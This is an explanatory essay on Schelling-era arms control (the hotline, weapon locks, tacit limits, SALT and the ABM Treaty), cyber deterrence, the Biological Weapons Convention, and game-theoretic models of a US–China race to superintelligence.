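Schelling and Halperin developed the argument in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), which drew on a summer study held by Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) the year before. They defined arms control as an "enlargement on the scope of military strategy", as quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009). Its three aims were to make war less likely, to reduce the political and economic costs of preparing for it, and to limit its violence if it came, according to an extract from Lynne Rienner Publishers. Gavin writes that members of the incoming Kennedy administration had copies of the book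 within weeks of the inauguration. Many of them came from Harvard, MIT or RAND, so they probably needed little persuading.

The new approach made negotiation harder in one respect, because judging whether a missile makes war more likely takes more technical analysis than counting missiles. New facts can overturn that analysis. In the summer of 1958, for example, experts on a nuclear test ban thought they could detect underground explosions of five kilotons or more with 80 to 90 per cent confidence. American tests that autumn showed that this confidence was justified only for explosions of twenty kilotons or more. Schelling expected such surprises in every negotiation. He also noticed that the more narrowly negotiators defined a measure, the more likely it was to favour one side. A larger package was easier to accept because some of its biases would cancel out.

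### A direct line to Moscow

Schelling and Jess Gorkin, the editor of *Parade* magazine, first proposed a direct emergency link between Washington and Moscow in 1958, according to Simon and Simon's *The Soviet Use of the Hotline in the Six Day War*. By 1960 Schelling wanted the two governments to agree on who would contact whom after an accident or false alarm, and to work out how each could reassure the other. He also suggested stationing Soviet observers at strategic points in the United States, where they could look around in a crisis and report home at once.

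FAS's *Hotline* recounts that the Soviet Union called for better communication between heads of government in July 1962, but only as part of a plan for general disarmament. During the Cuban missile crisis three months later, American officials took more than twelve hours to receive and translate one of Khrushchev's messages, according to Maranzani's *In Case of Emergency* (2013), and Khrushchev resorted to sending replies over Moscow radio.

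In December 1962 the United States proposed the link as a separate measure. The Soviet Union accepted on 5 April 1963, the two governments signed an agreement on 20 June, and the link opened on 30 August. Miller (2020) calls the 20 June agreement the first arms control agreement between the two countries. Ten days before the signing, Kennedy had spoken of their "mutually deep interest" in avoiding war (Stanley Center, 2020).

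The hotline used teletype machines, which print typed messages, and was never a telephone. Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* describes the cable and radio circuits that connected the machines. Each government wrote in its own language so translators could work from the exact words, and nobody had to reply on the spot.

The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. President Johnson used it to explain that American aircraft flying towards the fighting were going to help a damaged American ship. Two days later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used it to threaten military action unless Israel stopped its advance into Syria. Miller (2021), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, acknowledges that governments can send threats this way but still considers hotlines an inexpensive precaution. Other pairs of nuclear states have set up their own. Schelling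 deserves credit for proposing the idea early, though it became urgent only with the Cuban crisis. Nobody adopted his more ambitious plan for resident observers.

### Locks that need a code

Military commanders want nuclear weapons to work whenever they order them to and never otherwise. In 1958 Fred Iklé, a sociologist at RAND, led a study of how a weapon might explode by accident or be detonated without authorization. The risk from one weapon may be tiny, but it adds up across a large stockpile. For example, if each of 10,000 weapons had a one-in-a-million chance per year of exploding by accident, the chance of at least one such explosion over ten years would be nearly 10 per cent.

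Iklé's remedies included a combination lock on the weapon. In 1959 Wohlstetter and Rowen also suggested "locking devices requiring coded combinations" that only responsible military commands could release. They were worried because the number of weapons was growing and the services were spreading them over more places, partly to help them survive an attack, which makes a force harder to control.

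The lock interrupts the circuit that arms the weapon, so a thief or a crew acting without orders cannot set off the bomb without a number held elsewhere. Late in 1960, members of Congress visiting NATO bases found allied aircraft carrying American bombs with a single American soldier on guard. Government weapons engineers were already developing a suitable lock, and in June 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons in NATO countries. RAND had argued for locks early, but the visit to Europe and the engineers' prototype probably did more to prompt the order.

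The locks also let the United States keep weapons on allied aircraft without giving allies control of them. No treaty required the locks, but they were arms control in Schelling's sense, because the Soviet Union was also safer if no American crew could start a war alone. In December 1962 John McNaughton, then the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to use something similar. Some American officers disliked the locks because they feared the codes might not arrive in a war. American missile submarines had no comparable lock until the 1990s.

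### Limits nobody signed

Schelling thought much arms control would come about without negotiation, and he had already studied how people coordinate without talking. In experiments he described in *The Strategy of Conflict*, he asked people to choose heads or tails and try only to match an unseen partner. Thirty-six of forty-two chose heads. He also asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York without having arranged it. Most chose the information desk at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon.

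People chose heads even though it is no better than tails, and they chose a station even though another might have been more convenient. They did so because each expected the other to find these answers obvious. Schelling called such a solution a focal point.

Enemies in a limited war face a similar problem, because they have to recognise the same limit without discussing it. They are more likely to settle on a simple line, such as a river, a border or the difference between supplying an ally and sending troops. One side may accept a line that favours the other because neither can think of another that both would recognise. "No nuclear weapons" is a limit of this kind. A rule that allowed a few small ones against certain targets would leave each side guessing what the other thought the rule was.

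Schelling wrote in 1960 that the two powers already observed more tacit limits than people noticed. American bombers on patrol stayed behind lines that Soviet radar operators could recognise, and neither country jammed the other's military communications. Both had stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated, without a signed agreement or inspection. He called this pause a genuine instance of arms control and wondered whether it might last. It ended on 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing. Two years later a treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space, where they were easiest to detect.

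Nuclear non-use has lasted much longer. In a preface written in 1980, Schelling was thankful that no one had used nuclear weapons since Nagasaki, and he returned to the subject in "An Astonishing Sixty Years", an afterword in the 2008 edition of his *Arms and Influence*. In the 1950s the Eisenhower administration wanted people to treat small nuclear weapons like any other weapons, but by 1964 President Johnson was saying there was no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon. Schelling was struck that Israel did not use nuclear weapons against Egyptian forces in 1973, and that the Soviet Union did not use them in Afghanistan.

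Neither Egypt nor the Afghan resistance had nuclear weapons, so fear of direct nuclear retaliation does not explain why none were used against them. A tradition of non-use might explain it, but so might fear of drawing in another power or a shortage of targets that needed such a weapon. If Schelling was right that the limit on nuclear use holds because it is absolute, even one small use would badly weaken it.

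The clearest success of arms control without a treaty came in 1991. On 27 September, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw nearly all its short-range nuclear weapons from overseas bases and surface ships, and invited the Soviet Union to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev responded with similar measures eight days later. Both sides removed thousands of weapons, but they arranged no inspections, and American officials later doubted that Russia had kept all the promises.

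### Why limit defences?

By the mid-1960s the Soviet Union was building Galosh, a system of missiles around Moscow meant to shoot down incoming warheads. The strategists' reasoning implies that even a defensive system like this can be threatening, because a defence works much better against a weak attack than a strong one.

Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles with one warhead each, and a surprise attack destroys nine-tenths of the other side's missiles. Suppose also that 100 interceptors can stop 80 warheads. (The numbers are illustrative.)

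| | Warheads fired | Warheads stopped | Warheads that arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise attack | 1,000 | 80 | 920 |
| Retaliation by the survivors | 100 | 80 | 20 |

The interceptors barely help the victim of a surprise attack, but they protect the attacker from most of the retaliation. In a crisis, the side with interceptors has more reason to strike first, and its opponent has more reason to fear that it will. To get 100 warheads through again, the opponent would need 180 surviving missiles. If it still expected to lose nine in ten to a first strike, it would have to start with 1,800. A defence of 100 interceptors could therefore lead the opponent to build 800 more missiles, and a ban on interceptors would remove its reason to build those missiles.

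The conclusion changes if the interceptors protect missile silos rather than cities, because more missiles then survive to retaliate. The strategists therefore disagreed about American missile defence. Wohlstetter supported President Nixon's Safeguard system, which was meant to defend Minuteman silos. Kahn and Brennan also favoured defences, and Brennan disagreed with his arms control colleagues about this. Opponents such as the physicist Jerome Wiesner, who had served on the delegation in Geneva in 1958, doubted that Safeguard would work and expected the Soviet Union to respond by building more weapons.

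Soviet officials found the case against defences bizarre, as Gavin notes. When McNamara presented it to Kosygin in June 1967, Kosygin replied angrily that defence was moral and attack was not. After Germany's surprise invasion in 1941, Soviet leaders did not feel safe leaving their cities open to American missiles. By 1972 they had practical reasons to agree to limits. Their own system, Galosh, was not very good, and American engineers might soon build a better one.

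### The agreements of 1972

Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972, after two and a half years of Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited missile defences and had no end date. The Interim Agreement, usually known as SALT I, froze most long-range missile launchers for five years.

| Limit | United States | Soviet Union |
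|---|---|---|
| Sites for missile defence | 2 | 2 |
| Interceptors at each site | 100 | 100 |
| Launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Launchers on submarines, at most | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, at most | 44 | 62 |
| Bombers | No limit | No limit |
| Warheads on each missile | No limit | No limit |

In 1974 the two countries cut the number of defence sites to one each. The Soviet Union kept Galosh. The United States chose a missile field in North Dakota, but switched its system off within months of completing it. Both agreements also forbade interference with the satellites that each side used to check on the other. In 1960 Schelling had been unsure whether the two powers would learn to leave each other's satellites alone.

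Historians can trace the idea behind the ABM Treaty fairly clearly from the strategists and scientists of 1960 to McNamara's Pentagon and then to the negotiators. *The emergence of cooperation* gives an American community of experts a key role in creating nuclear arms control. But Nixon did not accept the theory. According to Gavin, declassified records show that he wanted nuclear superiority. Kissinger had written around 1960 that the main goal of arms control must be stability, but in office he said that political conditions, not the arms race, had caused every crisis. The two men were also giving up a system, Safeguard, that Congress might not have paid for anyway. It had survived a Senate vote in 1969 only because the vice president broke a tie.

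### What stability failed to deliver

The agreements limited launchers, so both countries improved what they put on them. The United States eventually fitted 550 Minuteman missiles with three warheads each and 496 submarine missiles with about ten each. SALT counted these as 1,046 launchers, but they could carry about 6,600 warheads. Gavin lists the weapons that followed, including the MX and Trident D-5 missiles, cruise missiles and the B-1 bomber. Their accuracy, speed and stealth made them better for attacking an opponent's forces, which stability theorists wanted to avoid. He calls this new competition more expensive than the old one and arguably more dangerous.

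Defenders can reply that the agreements did not cause the change, because the United States had begun fitting multiple warheads in 1970. But the negotiators could have tried harder to ban them, and Kissinger later regretted not thinking through their consequences. Schelling himself argued in 1985 that arms control had made sense until about 1972, when negotiators began to care more about the number of weapons than about which ones were dangerous.

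Gavin also asks why the United States needed a treaty at all. If nuclear retaliation is as terrible as the theory assumes, the poor Galosh defence around Moscow changed nothing, and Washington could have let the Soviet Union waste its money. This is a good objection to the claim that Galosh threatened American security. But military planners rarely assume that an enemy's system will fail. American officials had justified multiple warheads partly as a way to overwhelm Soviet defences, so Galosh helped to produce thousands of extra warheads even though few American experts thought it would work.

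The agreements did not bring lasting détente, the relaxation of tension that Nixon and Brezhnev had promised. In the United States, they energized critics who became known as neoconservatives. Gavin writes that Soviet generals who disliked the agreements pressed Brezhnev to deploy the SS-20 missile. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, President Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on a second SALT treaty, which never came into force.

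This criticism applies to politicians who presented the agreements as the foundation of a new friendship. It applies less to Schelling, who had compared the two powers to rulers exchanging hostages. He wanted to make war less likely between governments that might go on hating each other. Nobody can show that the agreements made war less likely, but the habits of inspection and data exchange that grew out of the talks helped later negotiators. A 1987 treaty abolished the SS-20 and the American missiles deployed to counter it, and treaties from 1991 onwards cut long-range forces deeply.

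### Stability and the allies' own bombs

Gavin's most serious objection is about the spread of nuclear weapons. The American promise to defend West Germany, which was already hard to reconcile with first-strike stability, was also meant to stop West Germany from building a bomb.

West German leaders would give up the bomb only if they believed the American guarantee. Their country was on the front line, so they wanted the United States to use nuclear weapons early against a Soviet invasion, and on targets further east rather than on German soil. Planning for early use undermined stability. But if the United States had fully accepted mutual vulnerability, its allies would have had more reason to build their own nuclear weapons, and Gavin thinks a German bomb might have led to war.

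In his account, the United States therefore never fully adopted the theory. It talked about stability but kept buying weapons that could attack Soviet forces, partly to reassure its allies. The Soviet Union also wanted to keep West Germany from getting the bomb, and the two powers dealt with that problem through a political understanding before they limited their own missiles.

West Germany promised not to acquire nuclear weapons when it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in November 1969, the month SALT began. It kept to this after the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in long-range missiles. Defenders of stability can argue that American troops in Germany and regular consultation over nuclear plans were enough to reassure West Germany. Gavin can answer that the United States was still buying weapons for attacking Soviet forces throughout those years. The case fits both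 explanations, but it does show that making two great powers feel safer can make a third country feel less safe, a possibility that Schelling's two-player models leave out.

### After New START

The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 to build defences against countries such as North Korea. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented several new Russian weapons, including a nuclear-powered torpedo, as answers to American missile defence. He may have wanted them anyway, but opponents of the Safeguard missile defence system had expected a rival to respond to such defences with new weapons.

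New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. It allowed each country 700 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,550 deployed warheads, counting each bomber as one warhead. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the limits, and in September 2025 Putin offered to observe them for another year if the United States did the same. Such an arrangement would have resembled Schelling's reciprocal restraint.

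The treaty expired in February 2026, and no agreement has replaced it. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) says that the Trump administration promised a "new era" of arms control among several countries but by September had not engaged constructively with Russia or China. China is expanding its arsenal and has never accepted a limit on its size. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests are still in force, and Washington and Moscow still have their hotline.

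## What happened when these ideas were applied to cyber conflict and biological weapons?

By the 2000s American officials were using the vocabulary of nuclear deterrence to discuss attacks on computer networks, and they had little theory of their own to use instead. Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist, judged in 2011 that thinking about cyber conflict was about as developed as nuclear strategy had been in 1950. Richard Clarke, a former White House adviser, and his co-author Robert Knake had warned in 2010 that deterrence was probably the nuclear concept least suited to cyber war.

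Arms control had already faced a similar test with biological weapons. In 1972 governments agreed to ban them with no way to check compliance, and the Soviet Union broke the ban on a huge scale.

### Why retaliation is harder to threaten

A government that threatens to retaliate has to know who attacked. William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defense, wrote in 2010 that a missile "comes with a return address" but a computer virus generally does not. Attackers can send their commands through servers in several countries, use criminals as a front or leave clues that point to somebody else. Nye's *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017) gives the example of thieves who stole 76 million addresses from the bank JPMorgan Chase. Many people blamed Russia, but the US Justice Department later identified a criminal gang led by two Israelis and an American.

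A government may also know who carried out an attack but be unable to prove it. After North Korea attacked Sony Pictures in 2014, the United States at first avoided explaining how it had identified the culprit, and many technical experts were sceptical. Their doubts eased after a press leak suggested that American spies had been inside North Korean networks, but the leak also exposed the source of the intelligence.

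Nye does not think this makes punishment impossible. An attacker can deny everything, but he never knows how good the victim's intelligence is.

A government also cannot display its best cyber weapons to frighten an opponent, because revealing them can make them useless. A missile is just as dangerous after the enemy has photographed it, but a cyber weapon usually depends on a software flaw that the software's owner can repair once he knows about it. Stuxnet, a program that most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked more than 1,000 Iranian centrifuges. After researchers found it in 2010 and analyzed it, Microsoft fixed the flaws it had used.

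An attacker cannot be sure what a cyber weapon will do. The target may have already repaired the flaw the weapon exploits, or its network may have connections that the attacker never mapped. The victim then has to guess what the attacker intended. The scholars Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan pointed out that a small power cut could be a warning, a failed attempt at something much larger, or a mistake by an intruder who was only exploring the network.

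Most attacks are also too small to justify a war. In December 2015, for example, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers for three to six hours. The Pentagon alone was reporting more than ten million attempted intrusions a day. In 2013 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, called nuclear weapons the ultimate response to a cyberattack, but nobody would believe a nuclear threat over stolen emails. The United States had the same trouble making its nuclear threats believable over Berlin, where much more was at stake. Jon Lindsay, another scholar Nye quotes, concluded that "deterrence works where it is needed most, yet it usually fails everywhere else".

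### Nye's broader version

According to RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, deterrence became part of American cyber strategy in 2003, when it mostly meant exposing attackers. In 2010 and 2011 the Pentagon put defence ahead of retaliation because attackers were hard to identify. By 2015 it was giving retaliation more weight, and officials stressed that the response to a cyberattack need not be another cyberattack.

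Nye thought the nuclear comparison had led people to define deterrence too narrowly. The aim with nuclear weapons was to prevent every single use, whereas cyberattacks are more like crime, which governments try to reduce. He listed four ways to make an attack look unattractive:

- Punishment, which can include sanctions and criminal charges as well as force.
- Denial, or defences and backup systems good enough to make an attack expensive or pointless.
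- Entanglement, where the attacker depends on the victim and would damage his own economy.
- Norms, which cost a violator some of his reputation.

A formula shows how these fit together. The value of an attack to the attacker is roughly:

(chance of success × gain) − cost of mounting it − (chance of being identified × chance of retaliation × harm from retaliation)

Suppose the gain is 10, the chance of success 0.9, the cost 1, the chance of being identified 0.5, the chance of retaliation 0.3 and the harm 40. (These numbers are illustrative, not Nye's.) The attack is worth 9 − 1 − 6 = 2, so the attacker goes ahead. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

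| Change | Value of the attack when the gain is 10 | Value when the gain is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 11 |
| Punishment: chance of being identified rises to 0.7 | −0.4 | 8.6 |
| Denial: chance of success falls to 0.6 | −1 | 5 |
| Entanglement: the attacker's own economy loses 3 | −1 | 8 |
| Norms: an identified attacker loses 5 in reputation | −0.5 | 8.5 |
| All four | −9.9 | −3.9 |

Any one of the measures is enough to stop the less valuable attack, but the more valuable one can be stopped only by combining them. Denial and entanglement work even if nobody identifies the attacker. Their effect varies from one attacker to another, and entanglement hardly restrains North Korea because it trades so little with the rest of the world.

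Nye's strongest example was commercial spying. The United States charged five Chinese officers with stealing company secrets in May 2014 and threatened sanctions the following summer. In September 2015, President Xi agreed with President Obama that neither government would steal intellectual property for economic advantage. China had previously rejected the distinction between such theft and ordinary spying. Chinese hacking of American firms seemed to fall for a while, but by late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

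The results of deterrence were no clearer in 2016. President Obama warned President Putin in September about interfering in the American election, and eight days before the vote Washington sent another warning through a channel between the two countries' Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. Russian hacking appeared to slow down, but critics said Russia already had most of what it wanted.

Nye saw little hope for arms control that counted cyber weapons, because the same program can be a weapon or a harmless tool, and a government that deleted its stock could quickly replace it. He preferred rules about targets, such as a ban on damaging another country's civilian infrastructure in peacetime, which a group of UN experts recommended in 2015.

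### Persistent engagement

Other American analysts thought deterrence was the wrong model for cyber conflict. Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett had argued that deterrence tries to avoid contact with an enemy by threatening force, but on connected networks the contact never stops. In *Toward a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace*, Fischerkeller (2017) summarised this argument and said that countries that held back were losing ground to those that did not.

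Their alternative was persistent engagement, which means constantly operating against opponents, inside their networks where possible, to find and disrupt their operations before they cause harm. US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, adopted it in 2018 as part of a strategy called "defend forward". That year a presidential memorandum authorised more offensive operations. On the day of the 2018 congressional elections, Cyber Command cut off the internet access of a Russian company that had been spreading political propaganda to Americans.

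Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett (2023), in *Letter to the Editor*, insisted that persistent engagement was an alternative to deterrence, not a way of carrying it out. They accepted that deterrence might still work against cyberattacks as damaging as an armed attack, but thought it had plainly failed against less damaging ones. As examples of persistent engagement, they cited American teams that went to Montenegro to study hostile hackers before the 2020 election, and the FBI's March 2022 dismantling of a Russian network of hijacked devices that Russia had not yet used against the United States.

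Nye had replied in The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace* (2019) that disrupting attacks also makes them less worthwhile for the attacker, and so reinforces deterrence. The dispute is partly about words, but it affects what counts as success. If deterrence is working, opponents should attempt fewer attacks, while persistent engagement can succeed even if they attempt just as many, as long as more of them fail.

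A more practical worry was that constant operations would make things worse. In *Rough and Ready Frameworks to Measure Persistent Engagement and Deterrence*, Healey described hawks, who expected American operations to push opponents back towards restraint, and owls, who feared the operations would provoke more recklessness. He wanted the government to measure which was happening. This resembles Schelling's question of whether two frightened governments calm down after a scare. The Atlantic Council's *Preparing the next phase of US cyber strategy* (2022) accepted that making opponents spend more on defence might help in some conditions, but warned that a faster pace of operations could make them more reckless. HCSS, a Dutch research centre, added that the policy would spread offensive tools to other countries faster.

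Deterrence still had supporters. In March 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up, recommended "layered cyber deterrence". *What is the Future of Cyber Deterrence?* (2022) contrasts this attempt to update the old concepts with the persistence theorists' rejection of them.

### The record so far

Neither approach has stopped the most capable attackers. In the Salt Typhoon operation, hackers believed to have Chinese state backing got into major American telephone networks, copied conversations and gained the ability to track intelligence officers' movements, according to Stanford FSI's *China Is Winning the Cyberwar*. Ferren, Segal and Doshi, in *The Cyber Gap* (2026), describe a more dangerous threat from malicious software that China has hidden in American water, energy and transport systems and could use in a war. They find that American attempts at deterrence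 have not changed China's behaviour, and that American offensive operations have disrupted individual campaigns without much reducing China's capacity. They add that AI models can now find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can repair them, though the models can also help harden software.

Iran kept up its cyberattacks even while it was in open conflict with the United States. *Changing China's Cyber Calculus* (Ferren and Segal, 2026) describes attacks on water utilities that at least twelve American states reported in July. Some operators lost control of their equipment, and water pressure fell. The article also cites a newspaper report that Iranian hackers shut down a British power plant for four days.

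On the other hand, no cyberattack on the United States has yet done damage comparable to a military strike. This may be because deterrence works against the most destructive attacks, because such attacks are hard to carry out, or because China is saving its access for a war over Taiwan. Fischerkeller and colleagues noted in 2023 that nobody had used cyber operations in a military crisis between nuclear-armed equals, so the most important case remains untested.

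The American position has moved further towards offence. In 2025 White House officials said that they wanted to make offensive operations a more normal tool, while the civilian agency that helps to defend American networks lost about a third of its staff. In March 2026 the White House's *President Trump’s Cyber Strategy for America* set out a plan to defeat opponents "before they breach our networks", encourage private companies to disrupt hostile networks, and respond outside cyberspace as well. RUSI's *Brief, Bold and Beautiful?* calls this emphasis on acting first a major departure, but the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy* (2026) finds that every part of the plan mirrors earlier policy. The Congressional Research Service's description seems closer for the military, which has had the authority to act first since 2018, but the larger role for private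 companies does depart from earlier policy.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s Cyber Strategy Falls Short on China, Iran*, Matthew Ferren doubts that the strategy will do much against China. He argues that weaker countries have strong reasons to answer American military force through cyberspace. The US military also has too few people to carry out cyber operations. Otto (2026), in *Pentagon cyber chief*, reports an official's admission that the military gets far more requests for these operations than it can fulfill.

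### A ban without inspectors

Deterrence had some early success with chemical and biological weapons. Nye notes that the threat of retaliation kept Hitler from using chemical weapons against Britain or the United States, while Japan used them against China, which could not retaliate in kind.

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence. The Army then destroyed its stocks. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the attacker's own troops, so officers had never found much use for them. The United States could also answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised Kissinger, argued that a cheap weapon of mass killing would mainly benefit poorer countries, and that the United States should not show them how to make it.

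The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It bans governments from developing, producing or stockpiling biological agents that they cannot justify for peaceful purposes. It provides for no inspections. A government that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its weapons programme. Around 1973 it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made medicines and vaccines. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a leak but could not prove it, and Meselson at first found the meat story plausible. Western governments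 learned the size of the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat institute director who defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted military responsibility for the Sverdlovsk deaths in 1992. Two years later Meselson's team showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

Satellites could count missile silos, but a plant that grows anthrax for weapons looks much like one that makes vaccines. Inspections would have been of limited help. Suppose a country has 10,000 suitable laboratories and factories, 50 of them illegal, and inspectors visit 100 at random each year. Over ten years they are almost certain to enter at least one illegal site. But if they recognise weapons work on only one such visit in ten, because the staff had time to clean up, their chance of catching the country falls to about 39 per cent. If only five sites are illegal,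 it falls to about 5 per cent.

The experience in Iraq was similar. UN inspectors arrived in 1991 with unusually wide powers, but Iraq did not admit to making biological weapons until 1995. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add inspections to the convention, partly because it did not expect them to catch cheaters.

Defenders of the 1969 decision reply that it helped to make these weapons disreputable. By Nye's count, 173 states had ratified the convention, so any government that wants biological weapons has to work secretly and illegally, and risks wide condemnation. No government today openly claims a right to own them. This effect is probably real, and the United States gave up little by making the decision. But a norm hurts only violators who are caught, and the Soviet Union avoided being caught for well over a decade. Some Soviet scientists later said they had assumed the Americans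 were cheating too, and without inspections, the convention gave them no way to check.

The United States could accept such a weak agreement because Soviet cheating did not threaten its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. An unverifiable ban would be much more dangerous if a country could win a war by secretly cheating.

### Four conditions

The comparison suggests four conditions that nuclear strategists could mostly take for granted.

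| Condition | Nuclear missiles | Cyber operations | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| An identifiable attacker | Usually, from the launch point | Often, but slowly and with some doubt | Doubtful, since an outbreak may look natural |
| Visible capability | Yes, once satellites could count launchers | No, because showing it helps the victim to block it | No, because production looks like vaccine work |
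| Damage both sides can estimate | Roughly | Rarely | Rarely |
| Few actors | Two at first, nine today | Many states and criminal groups | Few known programmes, but many capable laboratories |

A threat to retaliate works only if the attacker can be identified and both sides can foresee the damage. Arms control agreements depend more on visible capability, because governments can't count weapons they can't see. When there are few actors, governments can learn one another's habits and settle on unspoken limits, as the United States and the Soviet Union did.

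The concepts can still be useful when one condition is missing. Deterrence may well be preventing cyberattacks large enough to count as war, because the victim would work hardest to find the culprit and be most willing to respond. The conditions can also change, as they did when satellites ended the missile-gap scare. Investigators have become better at tracing cyberattacks, but nobody has found a way to count hidden software or germs as satellites counted missiles.

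## Is competition over advanced AI like a nuclear arms race?

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) through a programme like the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. AGI would do most intellectual tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Some researchers expect that AI systems would by then be doing the research that improves AI, which would quickly lead to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task.

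Scholars often make the nuclear comparison too. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that use it to draw lessons for governing AI, while Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that it is misdirecting policy. Whether the comparison fits depends largely on what people mean by a race. Two governments may race because each is better off racing whatever the other does, because each hopes the other will give way, or only because each expects the other to race.

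### Three games

The three tables below show the payoffs when two countries each choose between pausing and racing to superintelligence. A country gets 10 if it wins safely and −10 if the other does. In a disaster, where the winner loses control of its system, both get −90. If neither builds superintelligence, both get 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. The numbers are illustrative, and only the chance of disaster differs between the tables. The American payoff comes first in each cell.

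If the chance of disaster is 5 per cent whether one country races or both do, the result is a prisoner's dilemma.

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States pauses | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
| United States races | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 |

One argument is that racing is better for the United States whatever China does, and the same holds for China, so both race and end up worse off than if both had paused. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar argument in 2024, writing that any arms control agreement on superintelligence would probably be unstable because the incentive to break out would be too great. The commentator Hunter Ash adds that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, whereas building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act. A country that had held back would have nothing to retaliate with.

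Now suppose that a country racing alone has time to be careful and keeps the risk at 5 per cent, but two racing countries cut corners and raise it to 40 per cent. The race is then a game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses.

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States pauses | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
| United States races | 5, −14 | −36, −36 |

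In this case, a government gains by racing only if its rival pauses. If it is sure the rival will never slow down, it does better to give way. Each government therefore has a reason to commit itself, in Schelling's sense, for example by publicly vowing never to slow down. If both do this, both keep racing, which is the worst outcome for both.

The columnist Andreas Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, thinks the game of chicken fits AI better than the prisoner's dilemma. He describes two enemies holding matches in a room full of gasoline. Neither can credibly threaten to strike a match, but each can raise the risk of a fire. Kluth credits the image to Schelling, and it fits Schelling's idea of a threat that leaves something to chance, but it is better known from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who used it on television in 1983. Kluth adds that in the AI version the matches make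 sparks by themselves and build new matches. This changes the analogy more than he acknowledges, because brinkmanship only makes sense if backing down reduces the danger.

If the chance of disaster is 20 per cent no matter who races, the game becomes a stag hunt. The name comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, but either can leave to catch a rabbit alone.

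| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States pauses | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| United States races | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

Each country now does best by pausing if the other pauses, and by racing if the other races. In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher argues that the real race has this structure if the risk is high enough. The switch comes at:

risk of disaster = value of winning ÷ (value of winning + cost of disaster)

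With the numbers above, this is 10 ÷ 100, or 10 per cent. The same formula gives the greatest acceptable risk in a nuclear crisis. It gives 50 per cent only when disaster is exactly as bad as winning is good, whereas Ash thought mutual restraint would require a risk well above 50 per cent. The essay also treats building nuclear weapons as a prisoner's dilemma and using them, once both sides can retaliate, as a stag hunt, so the nuclear competition involved more than one game.

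The essay correctly concludes that fear of losing cannot turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, because the harm from losing does not appear in the formula. But the greater that harm, the surer a government must be that its rival will pause. In the last table, the United States should pause if it thinks China is at least 44 per cent likely to do so. If the harm from losing were 100 instead of 10, it would need to be at least 81 per cent sure. The two governments may also disagree about the risk. If Washington believes it is 5 per cent and Beijing believes it is 20, Washington races whatever Beijing does, and Beijing then races too.

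### More competitors and better information

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is an early formal treatment of the problem. Unlike the tables, which fix the chance of disaster in advance, it makes that chance depend on how careful the competitors choose to be. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of care from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus care finishes first. The winner's level of care is the probability that its AI is safe. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* measures the enmity between the teams.

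If two teams know that one leads by *d*, the follower can win by being less careful than the leader by slightly more than *d*. When the leader's care is *s*, overtaking is worth about *s* − *d* to the follower, and letting the leader win is worth *s* × (1 − *e*). The follower therefore gains by overtaking if *s* is above *d* ÷ *e*, so the leader has to keep its care at or below that level to stay ahead. The closer the race, the smaller *d* is, and the less careful the leader has to be.

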